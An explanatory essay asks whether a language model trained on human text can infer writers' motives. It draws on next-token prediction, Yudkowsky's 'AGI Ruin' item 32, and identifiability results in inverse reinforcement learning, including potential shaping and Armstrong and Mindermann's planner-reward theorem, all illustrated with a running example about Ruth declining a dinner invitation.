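# Can a Model Trained Only on Human Text Infer Human Motives?

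## What does it mean to infer a writer's motives from text?

Inferring a writer's motives from text means using the writer's words to work out why they wrote them. Historians do this with letters, and most people do it daily with the messages on their phones. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of human writing without access to the hunger, fear or affection that lay behind it. Whether they can still work out human motives affects how well they can predict people and what sort of agents they may become.

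Different motives can produce the same text. Suppose Ruth gets a dinner invitation from a colleague, Daniel, and replies, "Thanks so much for asking me, but I can't make it on Saturday. Have a lovely evening!" Ruth may be exhausted, or she may dislike Daniel. She may be saving money and unwilling to pay for a taxi, or she may be shy and dread a table full of strangers. Any of these motives, or several together, could have led her to write this exact note. The words "I can't" are weak evidence that she is unable to go, since people often write them when they mean "I don't want to".

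The reason matters for predicting what Ruth will do next. If she was tired, she will probably accept an invitation for next month. If she dislikes Daniel, she will find another excuse, though she might happily have dinner with someone else. If she is thrifty, she might come if a friend offered her a lift, and if she is shy, she might come to a smaller party.

Here, a motive is whatever moves someone to act. Some motives are drives, such as hunger or the wish to be liked, which are built in rather than reached by reasoning. Others are goals, which are outcomes someone is trying to bring about. Ruth's need for sleep is a drive, while saving for a deposit on a flat is a goal. Her shyness looks more like a drive, but it can lead to a goal, such as getting through the weekend without meeting anyone new. Her dislike of Daniel could be a plain aversion or a settled plan to keep him at a distance,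 and she may not know which.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) defines such a model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Training by next-token prediction makes these probabilities more accurate. An algorithm gives the model part of a real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's internal connections to make that token slightly more probable in that context.

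The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the true token. Suppose the model has read "Thanks so much for asking me, but I" and gives a probability of 0.6 to "can't" (treated here as one token) and 0.05 to "have". Ruth wrote "can't", so the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If she had written "have", it would have been about 3. The calculation does not include her tiredness, which is a latent variable, meaning that it influences the data but is not directly recorded in them. Andreas notes that models in training have only the documents, with no direct evidence of the internal states of the people who produced them.

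Developers repeat this step on a vast scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which only continues text. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, typed a question about who was president in 1880 into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. She got the rest of a sentence about someone who "was elected to Congress in 1887", not a name. In ordinary prose, the words after a question often don't answer it.

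To get an assistant, developers put the base model through post-training, a set of later stages that often reward some outputs over others.

### Predicting, representing and having a motive

Arguments about whether a model "understands" people tend to conflate three different things: predicting what a person will write, representing why they write it, and having the same motive.

Prediction is the easiest to measure, because the penalty described above measures it directly. A model predicts Ruth's note well if it gives high probability to her actual words. It might do this using only the conventions of polite refusal: thanks, then "but", then a vague statement that she can't come, then a good wish for the evening. Such a model would predict the note equally well whether Ruth was tired or hostile, since the words are the same in both cases, so it wouldn't need to tell which she was.

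A model represents a motive if it carries information about the motive and uses that information to predict what the person will say or do. Suppose Ruth's earlier messages mention three night shifts in a row. When predicting her later messages, a model that represents her tiredness would assign a higher probability to her suggesting another date and a lower probability to her going out dancing on Saturday. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can, for example, alter the internal activity and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

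Asking the model is a poor substitute for either test. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and compared their answers with probes of their internal states. The probes separated the two classes of text well, while the answers separated them poorly and often scored the human texts as more AI-like. Post-training made the answers worse on average in that task but better in a second one, judging whether negated statements were true. Neither task involved motives, but a model might similarly represent that Ruth is avoiding Daniel and still answer that she is probably busy. A bad answer about someone's motives is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent them.

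A motive shapes the choices of whoever has it, including in new situations. Daniel's sister may see that Ruth is shy, and predict her behaviour from it for years, while loving parties herself. A language model may likewise write a convincing refusal in Ruth's voice without being shy itself. Evidence that the model had something like shyness would have to come from its own conduct in matters unrelated to Ruth or dinner, for instance if it kept avoiding tasks that drew attention to it, whatever character it was writing as. A model has no body that needs sleep, so the nearest equivalent to tiredness might be a general tendency to cut work short as a job drags on.

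These achievements can also come apart in people. Ruth has her shyness whether or not she could give a good account of it.

### The sceptical claim

The best-known doubt about learning human thought from human words comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In item 32 he writes that "Words only trace our real thoughts". He argues that human thinking exposes only part of an outer surface layer, which is itself only partly intelligible, and that the "underparts" stay hidden, so nobody can put them in a dataset for a machine to imitate. He concludes that training a powerful system entirely on imitation of human words is hard and probably impossible. MIRI's revised version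 of the essay, last updated in May 2025, keeps the item word for word.

He allows one exception, for a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but he adds that such a system no longer really works as imitative human thought.

The premise of item 32 is plainly right about the note, since a dataset can contain Ruth's message but not her exhaustion. It doesn't follow that a model could never work out that she was exhausted, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim this. He is arguing against the hope that a machine could become powerful by copying human thinking from the outside, and so end up thinking as humans do. Under his exception, a system that succeeded by figuring people out might represent Ruth's motives in great detail without being moved by any of them. Item 32 therefore gives much more reason to doubt that a model will *have* human motives than that it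 will *represent* them.

Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team anonymously judged the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, and item 32 was among those that divided them most. One mostly agreed but called the item misleading, since typical plans for safe AI do not assume that the system is imitating human thought. Another found it unclear and said a lot depends on definitions. That seems fair, because the item is persuasive if "imitation" means reproducing the process that led Ruth to write. But if it means only producing the same words, then a system that reasons its way to them is also imitating, and the exception covers many cases.

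### Traces of causes in text

The opposing view is that text carries traces of whatever caused it, so a system trained hard enough to predict the text will tend to learn them. Yudkowsky himself defends a version of this view with Nate Soares in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a model reading a medical report about a patient who has become confused and begun to shake. The report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be", and the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal". The next word is "normal", so training slightly weakens whatever inside the model favoured "elevated". They argue that, over many reports, this process favours a model that has learned some medicine, because the words depend on what was happening in the patients'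 blood. They conclude that training on human text is not a fundamental limitation.

This sits comfortably beside item 32, once the exception is taken seriously. The blood is not in the dataset either.

Motives could leave traces in the same way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because those characteristics are stable, a model that infers them can better predict the speaker's other text. Ruth's shyness may not show in this note, but it may show across fifty notes in which she accepts coffee with one friend and turns down every party. Andreas extends the idea to beliefs, desires and intentions, and argues that language models can, in a narrow sense, model the agents who write.

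The medical example makes the case for inferring motives look stronger than it is, though. Somebody measured the ammonia and wrote down the result, so the next word corrects the model's guess. Ruth's reasons weren't measured, and if no later sentence depends on whether she was tired or hostile, next-token prediction never rewards the model for telling the two apart. Connor Blake raised the general worry in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky had described GPT-4's task as modelling the thoughts "whose shadow is your text output", and Blake asked how anyone knows that the shadow holds enough information to reconstruct the thoughts. The answer probably depends on the motive. Grief tends to affect what people write for months, while a passing reluctance to pay for a taxi may not show up in their writing at all.

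### Which models learn only from human text?

"Trained only on human outputs" describes base models, and even those only approximately. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists synthetic (machine-generated) data alongside public internet text and other datasets.

Assistants go through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer. They also reward answers that a program can check, such as in mathematics or coding, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mentions training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains in ability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. The success of current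 assistants therefore does not refute item 32, which concerns systems trained *entirely* on imitation.

People disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. Piper credits it with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. A reader replied under her column that a model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, and that fine-tuning merely shifts its predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, since an assistant still generates each token from a probability distribution. But while a base model's probabilities estimate how a human text would continue, after reinforcement learning they also reflect what earned reward. Laubrock describes an influential view that supports the reader, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns what it knows in the first stage of training and that post-training mainly teaches it format and style. If that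 is right, most of what an assistant represents about human motives came from human text.

The extra training makes models measurably worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments covering 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They scored models by the probability each assigned to the participants' actual responses, and base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

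Binz and colleagues also gave the models information about each participant, including age, education and questionnaire answers where available, but this barely changed how well the models predicted that individual. Further training on human behaviour did help. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from earlier experiments, predicted people better even in tasks it had not seen. The usual loss therefore seems to come from training assistants to give correct and useful answers, since the people in the experiments often gave answers that were neither.

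## Can behaviour alone settle what someone wants?

Ruth's note is a small sample of her behaviour. An observer who wanted to know why she declined could also look at her other messages, her spending and what she does every Saturday. But even knowing what Ruth would do in every situation she could ever face would not settle what she wants. Different wants can produce the same behaviour if they come with different beliefs or a different way of acting on those wants.

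Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the reverse task of extracting a reward function from observed behaviour. They suggested using it to teach a machine a skill by example or to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also identified the main obstacle, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

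### How the inference works

The usual model divides life into states (Ruth is at home, or at a party) and actions (set out, stay in), and assigns a probability to each state that could follow an action. A policy specifies what she does in each state. Rewards count for less the later they come, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward two steps away counts for γ² of its value. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. The observer knows Ruth's policy and how her environment works, and looks for a reward function R that makes her policy optimal or nearly optimal.

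A reward of zero for every outcome fits anyone's behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, 2018). To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that are small and mostly zero, and under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. These preferences give a simple answer, but they carry no information about Ruth, who may have dozens of mild likes and dislikes.

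The method can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a parallel tradition in economics and describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent. Economists use the same kind of inference to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over the years, and a model of Danish drivers' preferences let researchers estimate what a lower tax would do. Imitation learning, which trains a system to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation, could not have produced that estimate, because no Dane had bought a car under the lower tax.

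### Different rewards behind the same choices

Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Adding 5 to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the best policy as it was.

Potential shaping is a stranger case. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step now adds a reward for the state Ruth enters and subtracts one for the state she leaves. At step t, the discounted addition is γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The amount added when she enters a state equals the amount subtracted when she leaves it one step later, so the two cancel. After n steps, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to nothing as n grows, and the second depends on where Ruth started, which she can't change. Every course of action gains or loses the same amount, so the best one is still the best.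 Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and also proved that no other added reward preserves the best course of action in every environment.

The two rewards can describe very different people. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that R gives Ruth −2 for going to a party, 0 for going home to bed afterwards, and 1 for an evening on the sofa, so she stays in. If the party has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, R′ gives her −2 + 9 = 7 for going to the party and −10 for leaving it. The −10 comes one step later, so it counts as −9, and the party is still worth 7 − 9 = −2. Ruth stays on the sofa under both rewards, but R describes someone who finds parties mildly unpleasant, while R′ describes someone who loves arriving at them and hates leaving.

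People aren't perfectly consistent, so many methods assume noisy choice, in which the probability of an action rises with its reward:

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here β measures how reliably the person follows her preferences. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the option she prefers. With two options, the probability that she chooses the preferred one is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. Suppose Ruth picks a quiet dinner over a party 88 percent of the time. A gap of 2 with β = 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and a gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same probability. Ruth's choices reveal only the product of β and the gap, so they do not show whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares half as much and chooses more carefully.

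If the observer somehow knows β, the noise helps. If Ruth always chose dinner, the observer would learn which option she preferred but not by how much, whereas a rate of 88 percent reveals the size of the gap. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what various kinds of data leave open. For noisy choices with a known β, the two remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep the average the same. They stress that these results depend heavily on the noise having this exact mathematical form, which human mistakes probably don't have.

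Beliefs also make it harder to infer what someone wants from behaviour. Ruth may avoid parties because she dislikes strangers, or because she wrongly expects a room full of them. Rawat and Rust treat a policy as the product of rewards, beliefs about what follows each action, and the discount factor, and show that an observer can't recover all of these from behaviour without further restrictions. By their count, ten states with two actions each give 10 numbers describing behaviour and 211 describing what produces it. Assuming one part of what produces behaviour can make it possible to estimate another. They cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win and used this to estimate what each server believed about where to aim. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that behaviour also only partly reveals an agent's whole model of the world,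 which limits how well an observer can predict the agent in unfamiliar conditions.

Watching someone change her mind doesn't necessarily help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with correspondingly higher expectations. The two update in step and, for a broad class of policies, behave identically. If Ruth starts the year keen on parties and ends it avoiding them, an observer may be unable to tell whether she was receiving an extra reward or had started with high expectations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that most work on realistic models of human choice treats the person's policy as fixed, which avoids the issue.

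### What new circumstances can reveal

Many of these ambiguities shrink when the observer sees the same person in different circumstances. In the example of Ruth's Saturday, the observer might attach rewards to her actions, so that R′ gives her 7 for setting out to the party. Then the railway starts cancelling half of its trains, and whenever hers is cancelled she goes straight to bed. With R, setting out is still worth −2, so she stays on the sofa. With R′, she still gets 7 for setting out, but the penalty of 9 for leaving the party now applies only half the time. Setting out is therefore worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, which is more than the 1 she gets for staying on the sofa. The two rewards predicted the same behaviour while the trains were reliable, but they now predict different choices, so observing her for a single weekend can distinguish them.

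Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for people whose choices are partly random. Observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, or with two different discount factors, determines her reward function except for a constant added to every reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough.

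Without such variety, a reward function that fits perfectly can fail badly elsewhere. Suppose that accepting a dinner invitation leads to a lively evening or a dull one with equal probability. Scoring a lively evening 4 and a dull one 0 gives an average of 2, and so does scoring both 2, so the two sets of scores predict the same choices. If Ruth moves to a town where every dinner is lively, accepting is worth 4 on the first set and 2 on the second. If an evening at home is worth 3, the first set predicts that she will go and the second that she won't. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on outcomes, a reward function that fits everything in the old environment can assign any value to the actions whose consequences have changed. If nothing changes, the ambiguity usually does no harm, since the competing reward functions mostly favour the same actions.

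### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how Ruth turns wants into choices, whether perfectly or with noise of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a planner as any procedure, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. They model a person as a planner p and a reward function R, so her policy is p(R). The observer sees only the policy and must infer both p and R from it.

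To isolate the difficulty, they make everything else easy. Their observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, and so can predict every action without error. Suppose that Ruth accepts invitations to coffee and declines invitations to parties. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Accept coffee | Decline coffee | Accept party | Decline party | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
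| Rational planner with R | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Takes the higher score |
| Perverse planner with −R | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Takes the lower score |
| Fixed habit with zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accepts coffee and declines parties, whatever the scores |

Three different versions of Ruth would all send Daniel the same note. Rational Ruth likes coffee with a friend, dislikes parties and acts accordingly. Perverse Ruth longs for parties and hates coffee, but always picks what she wants least. Habitual Ruth wants nothing and acts out of habit.

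Any reward function fits any policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs Ruth's actual policy will do so whether she loves parties, hates them or cares only about collecting stamps. The proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it trivial.

Observing Ruth in new environments no longer helps to tell these explanations apart. If she is invited to a wedding, rational Ruth takes the option that scores higher under R, and perverse Ruth takes the same option because it scores lower under −R. Reversing both the scores and the choice rule leaves her behaviour unchanged in every other experiment too, such as cancelling her train or moving her to a new town. Habitual Ruth needs a new entry for weddings, but an observer who knows the complete policy already has it.

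Suppose a helper who can't tell R from −R must answer the party invitation for Ruth. The right answer is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a wrong answer would leave her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin would limit the average loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to generalise this result, showing that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

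### Why simplicity does not find the true split

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out Perverse Ruth, absurd as she is. In science, endless theories also fit the data, but scientists manage by favouring simpler ones.

One measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Whatever the simplest planner and reward that fit Ruth's behaviour are, one short instruction applies the planner to the reward, which yields her policy. Another turns that policy into a fixed habit and sets the reward to zero. If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and these two instructions take 200, the habit explanation takes at most 1,000,200. The habit explanation is therefore always among the simplest available. Perverse Ruth is just as simple, since producing her from rational Ruth requires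 only two minus signs.

A habit covering everything Ruth will ever do can be as short to describe as her shyness. It doesn't need an enormous list of actions, because it can contain the same compact rules about strangers and crowds that a description of her shyness would contain. The two descriptions differ only in whether they call the result a habit or a preference. Favouring simplicity therefore helps us choose a compact description of what Ruth does, but it gives us little help in deciding which part of that description counts as what she wants.

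Another simple explanation gives Ruth a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She is then perfectly rational, and all her mistakes count as things she wanted to do. Suppose she often accepts invitations three months ahead and cancels in the final week. Her friends may think she overestimates how much energy she will have, but on this explanation she enjoys accepting and later enjoys cancelling. A similar reward in economics is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability of each action in each state. Rawat and Rust observe that this reward always fits perfectly and usually isn't the true one.

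Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a believable account of Ruth will be *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record where she goes wrong and by how much. They point to experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to capture such details and also reflect human judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time. They prove that simplicity can't single out the true split. Their further claim that the true split is more complex than the absurd ones is plausible, but it is an informal conjecture.

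The proof also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true split has the code "0" and perverse Ruth takes a million pages. But the designer would already need to know the true split, or at least have decided that perverse people are unlikely, so the missing assumption would be built into the language. Measuring simplicity by the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either, at least for the habit explanation.

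Looking inside the person seems more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She matches his bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may think Bob's confidence means he holds those cards and want to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner. But this check works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Internal evidence can narrow the possible motives a great deal once an investigator has some idea of what the internal states represent.

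### What the observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. For example, the observer might assume that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy and familiar, which rules out perverse Ruth. The observer might also assume that regret is a sign of an earlier mistake, which would favour her friends' view of the cancellations. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

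Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model linking wants to behaviour will be free of error. Standard methods assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people give extra weight to the immediate present. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced those errors. So an observer can make progress without a perfect theory of human irrationality.

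Philosophers and economists reached similar conclusions long before anyone tried to program a machine to infer wants from behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, without reference to their feelings of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals a preference for the basket she bought. She should then never buy the other basket when she can afford the one she prefers. Real purchases can violate this rule, so we can test whether shoppers are consistent. But perverse Ruth is fully consistent and would pass the test. As Armstrong and Mindermann remark, people's failure to achieve a goal within their reach doesn't show that they wanted to fail.

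W. V. Quine raised the corresponding problem about meaning in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and with suitable adjustments to the translations of other words, each can fit everything the speaker would ever say. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, Quine's linguist knows everything about how someone is disposed to behave, but still can't tell which translation is correct. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one is.

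Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) argues that an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what her words mean must work out both at once, because she holds a sentence true on the basis of both. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that speakers are right about most things, as far as that is plausible, and then work out what their words mean. He thought this assumption was necessary for understanding anyone at all.

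David Lewis came closest to the modern problem in a 1974 paper with the same title. He asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his constraints, rationalisation, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, a version of charity that extends to desires, is roughly that Karl should want what we would want if we had lived his life. Rationalisation counts against perverse Ruth, and charity counts against a Ruth who cares only about stamps.

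Lewis also disagreed with Quine about what an ambiguity would show. If someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with either view. There may be a hidden truth about what Ruth wants, or there may only be more and less sensible descriptions of her.

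### People manage it every day

A common response is that the problem can't be serious, since people work out each other's motives all the time. Ruth's friends agree that she is shy, and nobody thinks that she secretly longs to go to parties but is bad at getting to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the observation but draw a different conclusion. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so if people reach similar verdicts, they must share assumptions that go beyond both the behaviour and a preference for simplicity. This may be partly because people consult their own drives when reading others. Ordinary success shows that workable assumptions exist and that a human brain can hold them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to give them to a machine, but it doesn't show that behaviour is enough without them.

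It is also hard to say how well people infer motives. Correctly predicting what Ruth does can't confirm that she is shy, because the perverse and habitual explanations make the same predictions. Asking her is better, but her answer is evidence only if she knows her own motives and reports them honestly, which we would also have to assume.

This hardly matters for most everyday questions. People can set the perverse explanation aside without refuting it, and ordinary evidence, such as Ruth's replies to other people's invitations, can then settle whether she was tired or dislikes Daniel. The theorem matters more for her habit of accepting invitations and then cancelling. Perhaps she wants company and misjudges her energy, or perhaps she wants to be invited and never much wanted to go. Reasonable people bring different assumptions to that case and may never agree, even with a longer record of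 acceptances and cancellations. A helper who favours the first explanation would encourage her to go, while one who favours the second would leave her alone.

### Can text supply the assumptions?

Human writing is full of judgements about motives. Novels, court reports and advice columns describe what people did and why: she cancelled because she was worn out, or he apologised only to keep his job. This suggests that a language model could supply the missing assumptions. A designer could describe Ruth's behaviour to the model, ask how plausible people would find each explanation, and give the most weight to those it rates highest. Any competent model would rate shyness as far more plausible than perversity.

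The proposal handles complexity well. If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right, a believable account of human motives contains a great deal of information that isn't in the behaviour it explains. That is too much for a short rule, but a large model trained on an enormous amount of text might hold much of it.

Training on human text doesn't escape the theorem, because writing about motives is also behaviour. A writer who wants to mislead everyone about Ruth, but always chooses the words that serve this aim worst, would write the same sentences as an honest friend. To treat "she was worn out" as evidence of tiredness, the designer must assume that people generally mean what they write about motives and are often right. Still, this one fairly modest assumption replaces a long list of human biases, and most people already accept it.

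The weak point is "often right", because a model can learn in this way only how people explain behaviour, including their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary explanations had been missing them. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and research in which the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values. A model that explains Ruth's cancellations must in effect follow somebody's judgement, and the most common view in its training text may not be the best. Its answers may also be a poor guide to what it has learned, as they were when Laubrock asked models to tell human texts from AI texts.

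Outside evidence could help check some of the results. Ruth's sleep records, for example, would help show whether she was tired. It is much less clear what record could show that her cancellations were mistakes, since that depends on what counts as a mistake for her.

Next-token prediction does reward a model for learning such judgements. Ruth's own messages are no more evidence for the rational explanation than for the perverse or habitual one. But the text may also include a friend's remark that Ruth "has always been shy", and a model that expects this remark will predict the friend's words better than one that doesn't.

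## Does predicting a writer require working out what moved them?

People sometimes explain someone's motives in writing, but most writing leaves motives out. Working out an unstated motive may still help a model predict what a person writes next, provided that the motive affects it.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a language model's task is harder than a writer's. He was answering the view that a system trained on human text can never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer might have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them in seconds. The model reads from left to right, so it gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With very large primes, multiplying is still quick, but factoring the product is slow.

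Cryptographers design hash functions to have the same asymmetry. A hash function turns any text into a short jumble of characters that nobody should be able to turn back into the text. If a web page gives each hash before its original text, a predictor has to recover the text from the hash, while the writer only had to run the function. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to manage this, but he uses the example to show that predicting a text can require abilities that writing it didn't.

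Ordinary text contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have foreseen. A rapper can spend an hour on a verse, while a model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person making up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading the speaker's entire social media history, and assigns a 20 percent probability to "mongo" coming next. Predicting the word that well would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker, even though saying it took no effort. He added that GPTs had not reached this level.

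Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast between making an error and predicting one. Suppose Ruth always thinks she can cross town in twenty minutes. She writes "There by seven!" and, at ten past, "Sorry, still on the bus". A model that shared her misjudgement would predict the first message but not the second. To predict both, it needs to represent both her estimate and a more accurate one. He compares such a predictor to an actress who can play someone's mistakes without being prone to them.

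These examples show that prediction can require knowing a hidden cause, but they don't show that it always does. A model can predict "evening" after "Have a lovely" without inferring anything about Ruth. The more a motive changes the words, the more inferring it helps a model predict them.

### What an inference is worth

We can measure the training penalty in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A word the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the penalty, a word it gave 1/4 adds 2 bits, and so on.

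Suppose Ruth has to name a quiz team and can choose from 1,024 words. She is homesick, so she picks one of the eight that remind her of the town where she grew up. A model with no information about her choice gives each word a probability of 1/1,024, and its loss is 10 bits because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A model that infers her motive and identifies the eight words gives each of them a probability of 1/8, and its loss is 3 bits. The inference reduces the loss by 7 bits, so training favours changes to the model that make it possible.

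But the earlier text has to supply the evidence for the motive. Suppose Ruth has 128 equally common moods, each of which leads her to a different set of eight equally likely words, making 1,024 words in all. Identifying her mood takes 7 bits of information and reduces the model's loss on the next word by the same amount, from 10 bits to 3. If her earlier messages narrow the moods to two, the model spreads its probability over 16 words and its loss falls by 6 bits, to 4. If they contain no trace of her mood, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 10 bits.

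Now suppose Ruth has eight stock excuses and uses each equally often, whether she is tired or dislikes her host. A model then has a loss of 3 bits on the excuse whether or not it can distinguish the two motives, so inferring her motive doesn't reduce that loss.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose Ruth's two motives for refusing are equally common, and she apologises in 60 percent of her refusals when she is tired and 40 percent when she dislikes the host. A model that can't distinguish the motives gives an apology a probability of 50 percent, and its average loss is 1 bit. A model that can distinguish them has an average loss of about 0.97 bits. The saving of 0.03 bits is less than half a percent of the saving from inferring that she was homesick, though it recurs with every refusal.

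### Predictive sufficiency

These cases suggest a definition of what a predictor needs to keep. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, calls a summary of the text so far predictive sufficient if the summary alone fixes the best possible probabilities for the next token:

p(next token | all the text so far) = p(next token | summary)

A model that keeps a sufficient summary of the past can drop everything else without predicting the next token any worse. In the example of the eight excuses, "Ruth is about to decline" is a sufficient summary, even without her reason for declining. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) points out that several summaries may be sufficient for the same problem. One could include Ruth's motive and another only her habits of phrasing, and we could not tell from the predictions which one a model was using.

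Also, information that is enough to predict the next word may not be enough to predict the rest of the document. If Daniel invites Ruth again later in the document, she will probably accept if she was just tired the first time, but not if she is hostile to him. To predict the whole document well, a model would have to keep both possibilities open even when both would produce the same excuse.

The text may also be insufficient. In *The Need for an External Observer*, Corielli (2026) argues that a reader needs only the text if learning the writer's circumstances as well would not change the probabilities for the next word. If it would change them, even an ideal predictor has what Corielli calls a sufficiency gap.

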